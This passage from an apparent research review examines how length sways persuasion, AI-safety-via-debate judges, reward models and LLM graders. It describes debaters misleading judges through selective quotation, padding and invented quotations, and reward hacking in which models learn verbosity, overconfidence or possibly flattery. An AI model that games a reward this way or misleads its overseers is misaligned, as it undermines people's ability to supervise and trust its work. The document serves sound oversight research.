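| AI on UK policy, human length and speed | about 350 | about 12 | 3.4 | about 10 points |
| Coached debaters on UK policy | about 280 | about 4.6 | 1.7 | about 10 points |

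The two studies counted claims differently, so their counts are comparable only within each study. In both, the shorter version of the AI made more claims per hundred words. The concise GPT-4 lost no detectable influence, but the AI limited to human length lost nearly a third of its effect. One explanation is that the first limit mostly removed padding, while the second was so tight that the AI also had to drop useful evidence. This is the same distinction between concision and omission used for Red's answers.

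Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only large differences, of at least about six or seven points. After adjusting for participants' initial beliefs, their estimate for the concise version ranged from 1.5 points worse than the usual version to 6.9 points better, so a small loss is possible but a large one is unlikely. The concise version averaged almost 600 words, so the result doesn't show that a person would abandon a conspiracy theory after a few terse replies.

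Removing the facts had a much clearer effect. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A version that gave facts without trying to persuade lowered belief about as much as the usual one, although it built much less rapport.

Facts only partly explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the human-length AI with well under half as many claims, so each claim apparently had more effect. They may have chosen better arguments or responded more closely to what the other person said. Among human persuaders, those who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening were about as persuasive as those who relied on information.

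It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little persuasive force, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last explanation is the rule of thumb Wood and colleagues describe.

Persuasion that relies on such shortcuts tends to fade sooner than persuasion that comes from careful thought. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI had merely overwhelmed people with text, but both effects were small by then, and the human one was no longer distinguishable from zero.

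These conversations included far more than Shu and Carlson's three claims without an obvious backlash. Costello and colleagues warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, which should have made them suspicious of a long list, but their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimated difference from the usual version was small but uncertain, so suspicion may have had some effect. Evidence that answers a person's own reasons for a belief is apparently harder to dismiss than a list of a cereal's good qualities.

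### What happened to accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive in the 2025 study also tended to make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. They estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The systems they tested averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16.0% inaccurate.

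The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. Models that try to produce many facts may just make more mistakes.

Listeners in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People who read 37 claims about public policy in a conversation of about 15 minutes had little chance to check them, unlike players in Among Us, who can compare an alibi with what they saw. A persuader could therefore add more claims at almost no risk.

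## How length sways the judge of a debate

Making many doubtful claims is riskier for a persuader when an opponent can answer them. Some researchers hope to use this risk to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a less informed judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be unable to work out the answer alone, but may still be able to tell whose objections hold up.

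The hope behind debate is that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, because an opponent can expose a false claim. Developers could then make models more honest by rewarding them for winning debates. But if judges favour whichever side writes more, the same training would make models long-winded.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. One argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one, usually over three rounds. Both could quote the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and an LLM judge 76%. When the judges saw only the question and the two answers, those figures were 60% and 48%.

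Judges did worse when a single model argued for one answer and took questions about it. The humans were then right 78% of the time and the LLM judge 54%. In 74% of the human judges' mistakes, the model quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and omitted those that would have refuted it, and the judge couldn't draw them out. These judges could not tell whether the model was leaving out evidence, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote the missing passage.

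The effect of persuasive skill also depended on whether the speaker had an opponent. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the LLM judge became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Making a lone adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate.

### What a longer argument can gain

Making a claim often takes fewer words than refuting it. Suppose each debater has 150 words, a claim takes 15 and a proper refutation takes 45. A debater who uses all 150 words for claims can make ten, and the opponent can answer three. If both allowances double, the debater can make twenty claims and the opponent can answer six, so unanswered claims rise from seven to fourteen. A judge who treats every unanswered claim as a point won will favour this debater, whether or not the claims are true.

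In a longer debate, the judge also has less attention to give each claim. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four LLMs to rank the arguments in written debates by strength. They compared the rankings with those from a formula that raises an argument's score when other arguments support it and lowers it when others attack it. For two acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, which had 39 and 33 arguments, the rank correlations were only 0.33 and 0.28, even with the prompting method that worked best overall. For the third act, which had 11 arguments, the correlation was 0.43. The acts differ in more than length, but the correlation was also higher (0.46) on a separate set of debates that averaged 13 arguments.

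A long argument may also look thorough, and a judge who can't check the evidence may assume that more arguments make a stronger case, as students with little stake in the issue did in Petty and Cacioppo's study.

If only one side of a debate writes more, the extra length can decide who wins. If both do, neither has an obvious advantage, but the judge may find it harder or easier to identify the truth.

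### When one side writes more

In one method Khan and colleagues used to improve their debaters, another model criticised a draft and the debater then revised it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were any better. To find out how much length mattered, they held a tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 aimed for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters with higher word targets earned higher ratings.

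The ratings measured how often a debater won, not how often the judge was right. A 300-word argument has room for more quotations than a 100-word one, so it may have deserved some of its advantage. Khan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their LLM judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, and they set strict word limits in their main experiments. The tournament explains why they chose those limits, but its models date from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how current models judge.

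Ko and colleagues measured how the length of one adviser's wrong argument affects an LLM's accuracy. The LLM made a final decision after reading the opinions of five advisers, which were also LLMs. Four tried to answer correctly and each gave a one-sentence reason. The fifth argued for a wrong answer, at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs. The advisers didn't reply to one another, so this was not a full debate.

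The table gives the deciding model's accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes. Each question comes with a short text, and if the text doesn't give the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. The smaller model was Qwen2.5 7B and the larger one Qwen2.5 14B.

| Questions | Smaller model, one wrong sentence | Smaller model, three wrong paragraphs | Larger model, one wrong sentence | Larger model, three wrong paragraphs |
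|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, text leaves answer open | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Race, text leaves answer open | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Gender, text gives answer | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| Race, text gives answer | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |

The longer wrong argument lowered the smaller model's score by 3 to 4 points on every kind of question. The larger model lost almost no points when the text left the answer open, but about 10 when the text gave the answer. On two other benchmarks, covering academic subjects and the use of software tools, both models lost less than 3 points.

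The advisers were copies of the deciding model, and the larger model wrote more. On the questions with a clear answer, its three paragraphs averaged about 250 words, compared with about 175 for the smaller model. The extra length doesn't fully explain the larger model's losses, because when the wrong adviser wrote a single paragraph of 100 to 110 words, the smaller model lost about 2 points and the larger one still lost 4 to 5. The larger model may also have written better arguments.

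One text described a man receiving counselling at a crisis centre and a woman who was "an experienced therapist who was able to help". The question was who provided counselling. Several advisers correctly named the woman in one sentence each. The wrong adviser argued for five sentences that the text didn't provide enough information, and the larger model agreed. That model may have been especially easily swayed by long arguments for doubt, which would fit its strong results on questions where doubt was the right answer.

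Ko and colleagues suggest that one verbose adviser can do as much damage as additional adversaries. This was roughly true for the smaller model on questions with a clear answer. But on those questions the larger model lost 16 to 18 points when a second adviser argued for the wrong answer in one sentence, considerably more than when a single wrong adviser wrote three paragraphs.

Human judges may also favour the longer side, though the evidence is less certain. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One LLM accused the real culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and the participant decided which accusation was right. In some debates, the researchers made one side longer. In others, they had one side use jargon, use faulty logic or keep returning to a point from its opening.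 They altered the right side as often as the wrong one, which let them measure persuasion separately from accuracy.

Lengthening one side of a debate raised its chance of winning by 11.1 percentage points, so a side that would have won half its debates would win about 61%. Only 72 people judged these debates, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the effect is not statistically significant on its own. The four techniques together gave the altered side an 8.6-point advantage (2.9 to 14.2), which is significant. The researchers found no evidence that any technique was stronger than the others.

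The longer side gave an additional reason, with its own facts and explanation, as well as using more words. In one story, Fiona Duncan steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom, and her pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The main case against Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest, was that he went to a restroom from which he could have seen the necklace. The additional reason was that his baggy suit had large pockets. One participant who read a longer case against Barrow found it more persuasive because of the pockets, apparently responding to the extra evidence, weak as it was, rather than to the length.

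The result is therefore not clear evidence of length bias. To test for that, the researchers would have needed to change the length without changing the content, for example by stating the same single reason in forty words and in eighty.

Liu and colleagues also used only debates in which the alteration had moved at least one of six LLM judges towards the altered side and none away from it. An ordinary long argument would probably have less effect.

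Their participants also got little help from the debates, identifying the culprit about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance. People with so little to guide them may rely more on how complete a case looks than the human judges did in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they were right 88% of the time.

Of the four techniques, length was the easiest to notice. Fifteen of the 72 people who judged those debates identified both the longer side and its use of extra words. For each of the other techniques, only six people did the equivalent. Across all four, participants who identified the altered side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a technique may help people resist it, but the researchers asked about bias after the vote, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

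### When both sides write more

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave both sides the same word limit and raised it from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One copy of a model explained the right answer, another argued for a wrong one, and a third judged. Neither side could reply to the other. The researchers repeated this with five fairly small open models.

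The error measure reflects both how often the judge was wrong and how confident it was in its mistakes. It adds up the judge's confidence in its wrong verdicts and divides by its total confidence in all its verdicts. Suppose a judge gets one question in five wrong. If its confidence is 0.9 in the wrong verdict and 0.4 in each of the four right ones, the score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.6) = 36%. If its confidence is 0.2 in the wrong verdict and 0.8 in each right one, the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 3.2), or about 6%.

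For most of the models, confident misjudgment was lowest at limits of about 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, Mistral 7B's score climbed again, while Phi-4 14B's stayed fairly low. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs to recognise the truth, while long ones give the persuader more room for emotional appeals.

The experiment is weak evidence for an ideal length. The model explaining the truth had instructions to be neutral and concise, while its opponent had instructions to be forceful and emotional. The opponent may have written much more within the 300-word limit, in which case the experiment partly tested what happens when one side writes more. The score can also fall when a judge makes just as many mistakes but becomes less sure of them.

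The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments did not seem to need short arguments. Sixteen judges answered a questionnaire before the researchers enforced word limits. Nine said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said that length made no difference. A later experiment compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Across all the experiments in which humans judged finished debates, including this one, accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. These results show no sign that long arguments seriously hurt judges' accuracy when both sides wrote them.

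Khan and colleagues had LLM judges read debates of up to six rounds and found that they were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate in longer debates. How much length reduces accuracy may therefore depend heavily on the judge's ability.

### Word limits, quotations and rubrics

A word limit stops one side from gaining an advantage just by writing more. Telling the models how much to write isn't enough, because Claude sometimes exceeded its target by 70 words. Khan and colleagues therefore asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They allowed the lone adviser 300 words per argument, so that judges could read up to 900 words in either setting. This means debate's better results were not simply due to a larger word allowance.

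Because of the 70-word minimum, these debates can't show how a very terse debater would do. Within the length limits, stronger debaters tended to use more verified quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations.

A length limit doesn't stop a debater from filling the available space with claims that take longer to refute than to make. It can also hurt a true case that needs more space. An honest debater may have to connect several facts to explain why an attractive answer is wrong, while the opponent only has to repeat that answer.

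Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong to find out why, and often found more than one cause. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question or repeating one it had already used. Better choices would probably have helped it more than extra words. But in 26% of the debates the right answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences from the text. A tight length limit is most likely to hurt in cases like these, although the analysis can't show whether more space would have changed the verdicts.

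In the experiment, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This result doesn't support letting judges ask for detail where they need it over raising the length limit for everyone.

The questions also suited short arguments, because the stories were only about 7,000 tokens long and one passage could sometimes decide the answer. A dispute about a scientific theory may have no such passage. In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters handle complicated cases by narrowing their disagreement until the judge has to settle only a small part of it. A debater defending a long and complicated truth could then win without the judge having to read all of it, provided the debaters can find a part small enough to check.

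Verified quotations make some false claims harder to defend, because a debater can't invent a passage and have the program verify it. Khan and colleagues found that the LLM judge was less accurate when it saw only the debaters' arguments than when it saw both arguments and quotations, and most accurate when it saw only the quotations. On balance, the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side. Removing assertions while keeping the evidence is closer to concision than a word limit is, since a debater can meet a limit by cutting either.

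Of the human judges who answered the questionnaire, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations. Some LLM judges, though, accepted quotations marked as unverified despite instructions not to trust them. Verification also requires a source that both sides accept, which many disputes lack.

Liu and colleagues propose a rubric that would have judges assess each side's evidence, logic and replies before choosing a winner. They note that checklists and similar aids have made court decisions more consistent. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, however, and the researchers did not test a rubric for debates.

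Their own results give mixed support for directing people's attention to evidence. Participants who explained their choice mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The advantage was large in the necklace story (85% against 25%), where the heel marks pointed to the thief. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did worse than the rest (63% against 76%). Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect people from the four techniques. On altered debates, people who relied on it chose the altered side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who explained a verdict.

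The wording of a rubric would matter too. A rubric that gave credit for every point the other side failed to answer would reward a debater for making ten low-effort claims when the opponent had room to refute only three.

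## How reward models and LLM judges score length

A judge that favours long arguments may pick the wrong winner in one debate, but a model trained on its verdicts may learn to write at length in every conversation. Most research on this problem uses chatbots that answer a single question without an opponent, but developers can use the same methods to train models that later negotiate or play Werewolf.

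### From preferences to padding

Training often begins with pairs of answers to the same question. People or LLMs choose the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learns to give every answer a score, *r*, that predicts those choices. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

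P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula predicts that each answer wins half the time when their scores are equal, and that A wins 73% of the time when it scores one point higher.

Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score well, but penalise it for moving too far from how it wrote before. If this training works perfectly, the new chance of each answer is proportional to:

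(old chance) × e^(r / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The lower it is, the more the scores matter.

A reward model can pick up a preference for length from the human choices used to train it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an LLM that favoured longer answers matched 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models. Longer answers often deserve to win because they contain more useful information. But the choices don't show why an answer won, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

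Suppose people choosing between two equally good answers pick the one that is 100 words longer 57% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer higher by ln(57/43), or about 0.28. The model's score for an answer is then the answer's quality plus 0.28 per 100 words. Suppose also that a chatbot can answer a question in three ways, and that padding makes the answer worse.

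| Answer | Words | Quality | Score | Share before training | Share after training, β = 0.1 | Share after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 2.0 | 2.28 | 80% | 25% | 2% |
| Some padding | 200 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Heavy padding | 400 | 1.5 | 2.62 | 5% | 47% | 88% |

Before training, the answers average 130 words, with an average quality of 1.96. After training with the weaker penalty (β = 0.05), they average about 370 words, and their average quality falls to 1.55. But the average score rises from 2.32 to 2.60, so a developer who watched only the score would think the chatbot was improving.

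Training has also made the chatbot favor padding more strongly than people do. The people in this example would choose the heavily padded answer over the plain one 58% of the time, but the trained chatbot writes it 88% of the time.

According to research that Lamparth and colleagues review, the relation between an answer's length and its reward-model score flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, which limits how much a chatbot can gain by padding. Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid length bias. In one such experiment, a length penalty made answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the models' implied scores in 11 of 12 settings.

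### How much judges favour length

Measuring length bias requires pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) created them by instructing an LLM to pad an answer with redundant sentences without adding new information. *AudioJudge* (2025) used pairs of spoken answers that had received equal ratings. Every judge model it tested preferred the longer answer.

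In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five LLM judges on 50 pairs, each with an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The expansion was mostly filler, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

| Judge | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
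| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which may be chance. Even if it isn't, Claude's preference may not be a bias, since a good judge could reasonably mark down filler for wasting the reader's time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current judges, but they show that developers can't assume a judge's bias runs in a particular direction.

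Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. They chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so none of them simply preferred short text. But this is an easy test of omission, because the shortened answer stopped early and the judge had the complete one beside it. A judge reading Richard Ofshe's reply about the states had no fuller reply to compare it with.

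Formatting can distort measurements of length bias. Four of Soumik's five judges preferred answers with headings, bullet points and similar markup to plain prose with the same content, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Some reward models also favour bold text or exclamation marks. Longer answers have more room for all of these, so the effects of formatting may look like length bias in a study that ignores formatting.

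Human judges also prefer longer responses to some extent. In the spoken conversations of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), length bias was 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for human judges, so replacing an LLM judge with people would probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

Even a judge with no length bias may give too much credit for detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about pictures. In one example, a model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly said that the picture didn't show the name, while the second gave an invented name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The model chose the second, even though, when asked the question directly, it recognised that the picture didn't show the name.

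GPT-4o agreed with human judges 59 percentage points more often when the humans preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. With answer lengths equalised, the gap was still 45 points. A similar judge scoring Among Us dialogue might prefer an invented alibi to "I didn't see", even if both were the same length.

### Correcting win rates

One of the best-known corrections for length bias came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline's win rate against itself was 50% by definition. Prompting the same model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

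To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's decisions. In simplified notation:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. M is the model's overall advantage over the baseline. The term I adjusts for how the two compare on instructions of different difficulty. In the middle term, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affected the results. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows.

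The researchers then set d to zero to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Suppose a terse model has M + I = 0.2 and a length term of −0.9. Its predicted win rate is logistic(−0.7), or 33%, and setting d to zero raises it to logistic(0.2), or 55%.

The length correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, moved up 20 places in AlpacaEval's ranking.

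This correction assumes that none of the length effect reflects quality. Dubois and colleagues tested a case where that is false by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness rather than to missing content, and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

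A length-controlled score can therefore restore points that a terse model lost for omitting information, as well as those it lost to length bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* helps to explain why by separating two influences on a win rate: desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, and information mass, the length-dependent amount of information in the answer. A judge is right to penalise an agent for low information mass if the listener needed the missing information, but not if the listener already had it.

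### Penalising length during training

Developers can also subtract a length penalty from the reward while they train a model:

new reward = r − λ × (tokens / 100)

Here λ is the number of points deducted per 100 tokens. Every extra token lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the question, although some questions need long answers.

In the padding example, subtracting 0.28 points per 100 words would exactly cancel the bonus. The chatbot trained with β = 0.1 would then write the plain answer about 94% of the time. If the developers subtracted 0.78 points instead, an answer would lose a net 0.50 points per 100 words, and the plain answer would score 1.50. A 20-word answer whose quality was only 1.8 because it left out something useful would score 1.70, so the chatbot would learn to leave out useful information.

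Choosing the right penalty is hard because nobody observes quality and the length bonus separately. Balancing the training data so that longer answers don't win more often has a similar problem. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which balancing lowered a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model may have learned little beyond favouring long answers, or the balancing may have removed useful evidence about quality.

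### Reward models that penalise length

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on choosing between a right and a wrong answer to school maths problems. The concise right answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The researchers then had an LLM lengthen the right answers to an average of 477 words.

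They also tried to remove the bias from inside each reward model. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, **h**, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose right answers, subtracted the average for concise right answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, **p**, is a direction that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lies along it:

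**h**(new) = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

The table shows how often each reward model chose the right answer.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer | Verbose right answer, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
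| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa was no better than guessing when the answers were similar in length. It seemed accurate on the verbose answers only because the right one was longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI's model chose the wrong answer 44% of the time when the right one was verbose, compared with 19% when it was concise. Some of this drop in accuracy may be fair, because the LLM that lengthened the answers could have made them confusing or introduced mistakes.

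Removing the verbosity direction helped all four newer models, though the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. It had little effect on their accuracy on concise answers. On a broader benchmark, average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

This method assumes that a single direction captures the bias and carries little useful information about quality. Fein and colleagues aimed only to stop length from affecting the score when correctness was the same. This makes sense for maths, where a short solution and a long one can both be right. But in a negotiation or a game of bluff, two answers can both be true while one leaves out a crucial fact.

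Lamparth and colleagues tested another correction, which estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. It assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length. Across answers to many questions, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model usually chooses between answers to the same question. When five reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each question, the average size of the correlation within a question rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the models favoured longer answers before the correction and shorter ones afterwards.

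### What replaces length

Removing a length bias may lead a model to exploit another weakness in its reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To test for it, they trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model, using no length penalty, a moderate one (λ = 4) or a strong one (λ = 8). They repeated each training run four times and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions and free-response trivia questions.

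| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17%. It also made the model slightly more confident and much less accurate on trivia, although its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Its stated confidence became less predictive of which answers were right.

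Hedging probably connects these results. Models often add qualifications when they are unsure, which makes their answers longer, and reward models tend to score answers higher when they sound certain. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a right answer, the five reward models ranked it above a wrong one an average of 22.6 percentage points less often. A length penalty further discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

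The loss of hedges doesn't fully explain why the model got more trivia questions wrong, since an answer can be right or wrong with or without them. The researchers didn't directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. Trivia accuracy after the strongest penalty is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

The penalties may also have done much more than cancel the reward model's bias toward length. The researchers chose the penalty sizes in advance instead of matching them to the model's measured preference for length. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 6%, from 192 to 204 tokens, although a 256-token limit may have restricted further growth. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pressure to be brief can do damage than that correcting for length bias always does.

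Rewarding brevity might encourage agreement as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and in the training experiment the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned its answers when a user objected.

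Developers could easily miss a substitution like this because they often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training leads the chatbot to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in it. The outcome of training also depends on what the chatbot tended to write beforehand. To tell the two apart, developers have to train the chatbot, or at least use the reward model to select among its answers, and then measure other traits such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed included enough of this evidence.

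### Scoring a terse player

These biases could affect how a scorer rates players in adversarial dialogue. A reward model that added 0.28 points per 100 words would score Red's eighty-word answer 0.18 points higher than the equally informative fifteen-word one, raising the longer answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%. The error is small for one message, but training on the scores would enlarge it, as in the padding example. The scorer would also undervalue an agent that regularly won with short answers.

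A scorer that prefers brevity would rightly favour the fifteen-word answer over the eighty-word one, but it would wrongly favour the eight-word answer over both, because it couldn't detect the omission from the text alone. Training on its scores would teach Red to leave out incriminating facts, and possibly honest doubts.

Direct evidence from adversarial dialogue is limited. Khan and colleagues ran a debate tournament, but its longer arguments had room for more evidence. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a similar contest between two advocates trying to persuade an LLM judge on hard legal questions. The measurements by Soumik, Dubois, Fein and Lamparth come from single answers with no opponent. *MTalk-Bench* used multi-turn conversations, but the speakers were not trying to defeat each other.

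The claim that length bias would lead a scorer to misjudge players in Werewolf or a negotiation is an inference. An opponent might reduce the effect by pointing out padding or asking about a missing fact before the scorer decides, but a small preference for length could add up over a long conversation.

The effect of length bias on rankings also depends on how much the agents differ in length. *AudioJudge* found that its judges' length bias had little effect on how models ranked, partly because the bias didn't favour particular models. A terse agent competing against wordy ones, however, would be at a disadvantage in every comparison.

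Developers can avoid the scorer's length bias by rewarding an agent for winning the game instead of for how its messages read. This works in Werewolf, where the rules determine the winner, but not in a debate, where a judge picks the winner.

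## How length distorts tests of strategic ability

Many tests of strategic ability rely on a judge, whose length bias can affect the score. Counting wins avoids that bias but may reward a skill other than strategy. Limiting how much each model can write also distorts the results, because the limit hurts some models more than others.

### Graders that read the transcript

Some tests have a language model read a finished conversation and score how well each speaker did. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), an evaluator LLM scores agents in simulated negotiations and deception scenarios, partly on how far they achieved their social goals. Suppose one seller argues eloquently for a chair's value and then accepts $80, while another writes "$85 is my lowest" and gets it. The second seller did better, but a grader may still give the first one credit for the arguments.

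A grader told to ignore length may still be influenced by it. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to judge simulated job interviews, with the instruction "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". Both judges slightly preferred shorter interviews, but they more strongly preferred interviews with longer individual utterances. Checking only total length would have missed this second preference, which could count against a terse agent. The longer utterances may also have been better, since the study did not match them for content.

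A similar problem affects tests in which a model reads transcripts to catch liars. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse on Kao and colleagues' LLM games than on their human games. The LLMs may have lied better than the humans, or GPT-4 Turbo may have struggled with the LLM games' much longer transcripts. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), models had to identify a target player from records of 100 to 1,000 rounds of play, and every model did worse as the records got longer. How accuracy varied with the length of a model's own answer differed between models.

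*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) defines success by the results of the game, such as how efficiently the negotiators allocated their resources, and uses an LLM judge only to help explain those results. The judge's labels suggest that agents often withdrew from negotiation, or narrowed it too soon, in rounds where they failed to improve. This pattern would count against terseness, but a judge might label a conversation as withdrawal partly because it is short. The researchers treat the labels as correlated with the failures, not as evidence of what caused them.

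### Limits on length

Giving every model the same token limit can handicap those that need more text. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning, a version that reasons at length before it answers. Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 379 tokens per answer, and Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% with about 6,066. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's score fell to 53.5%, while the scores of models without this kind of reasoning stayed fairly stable.

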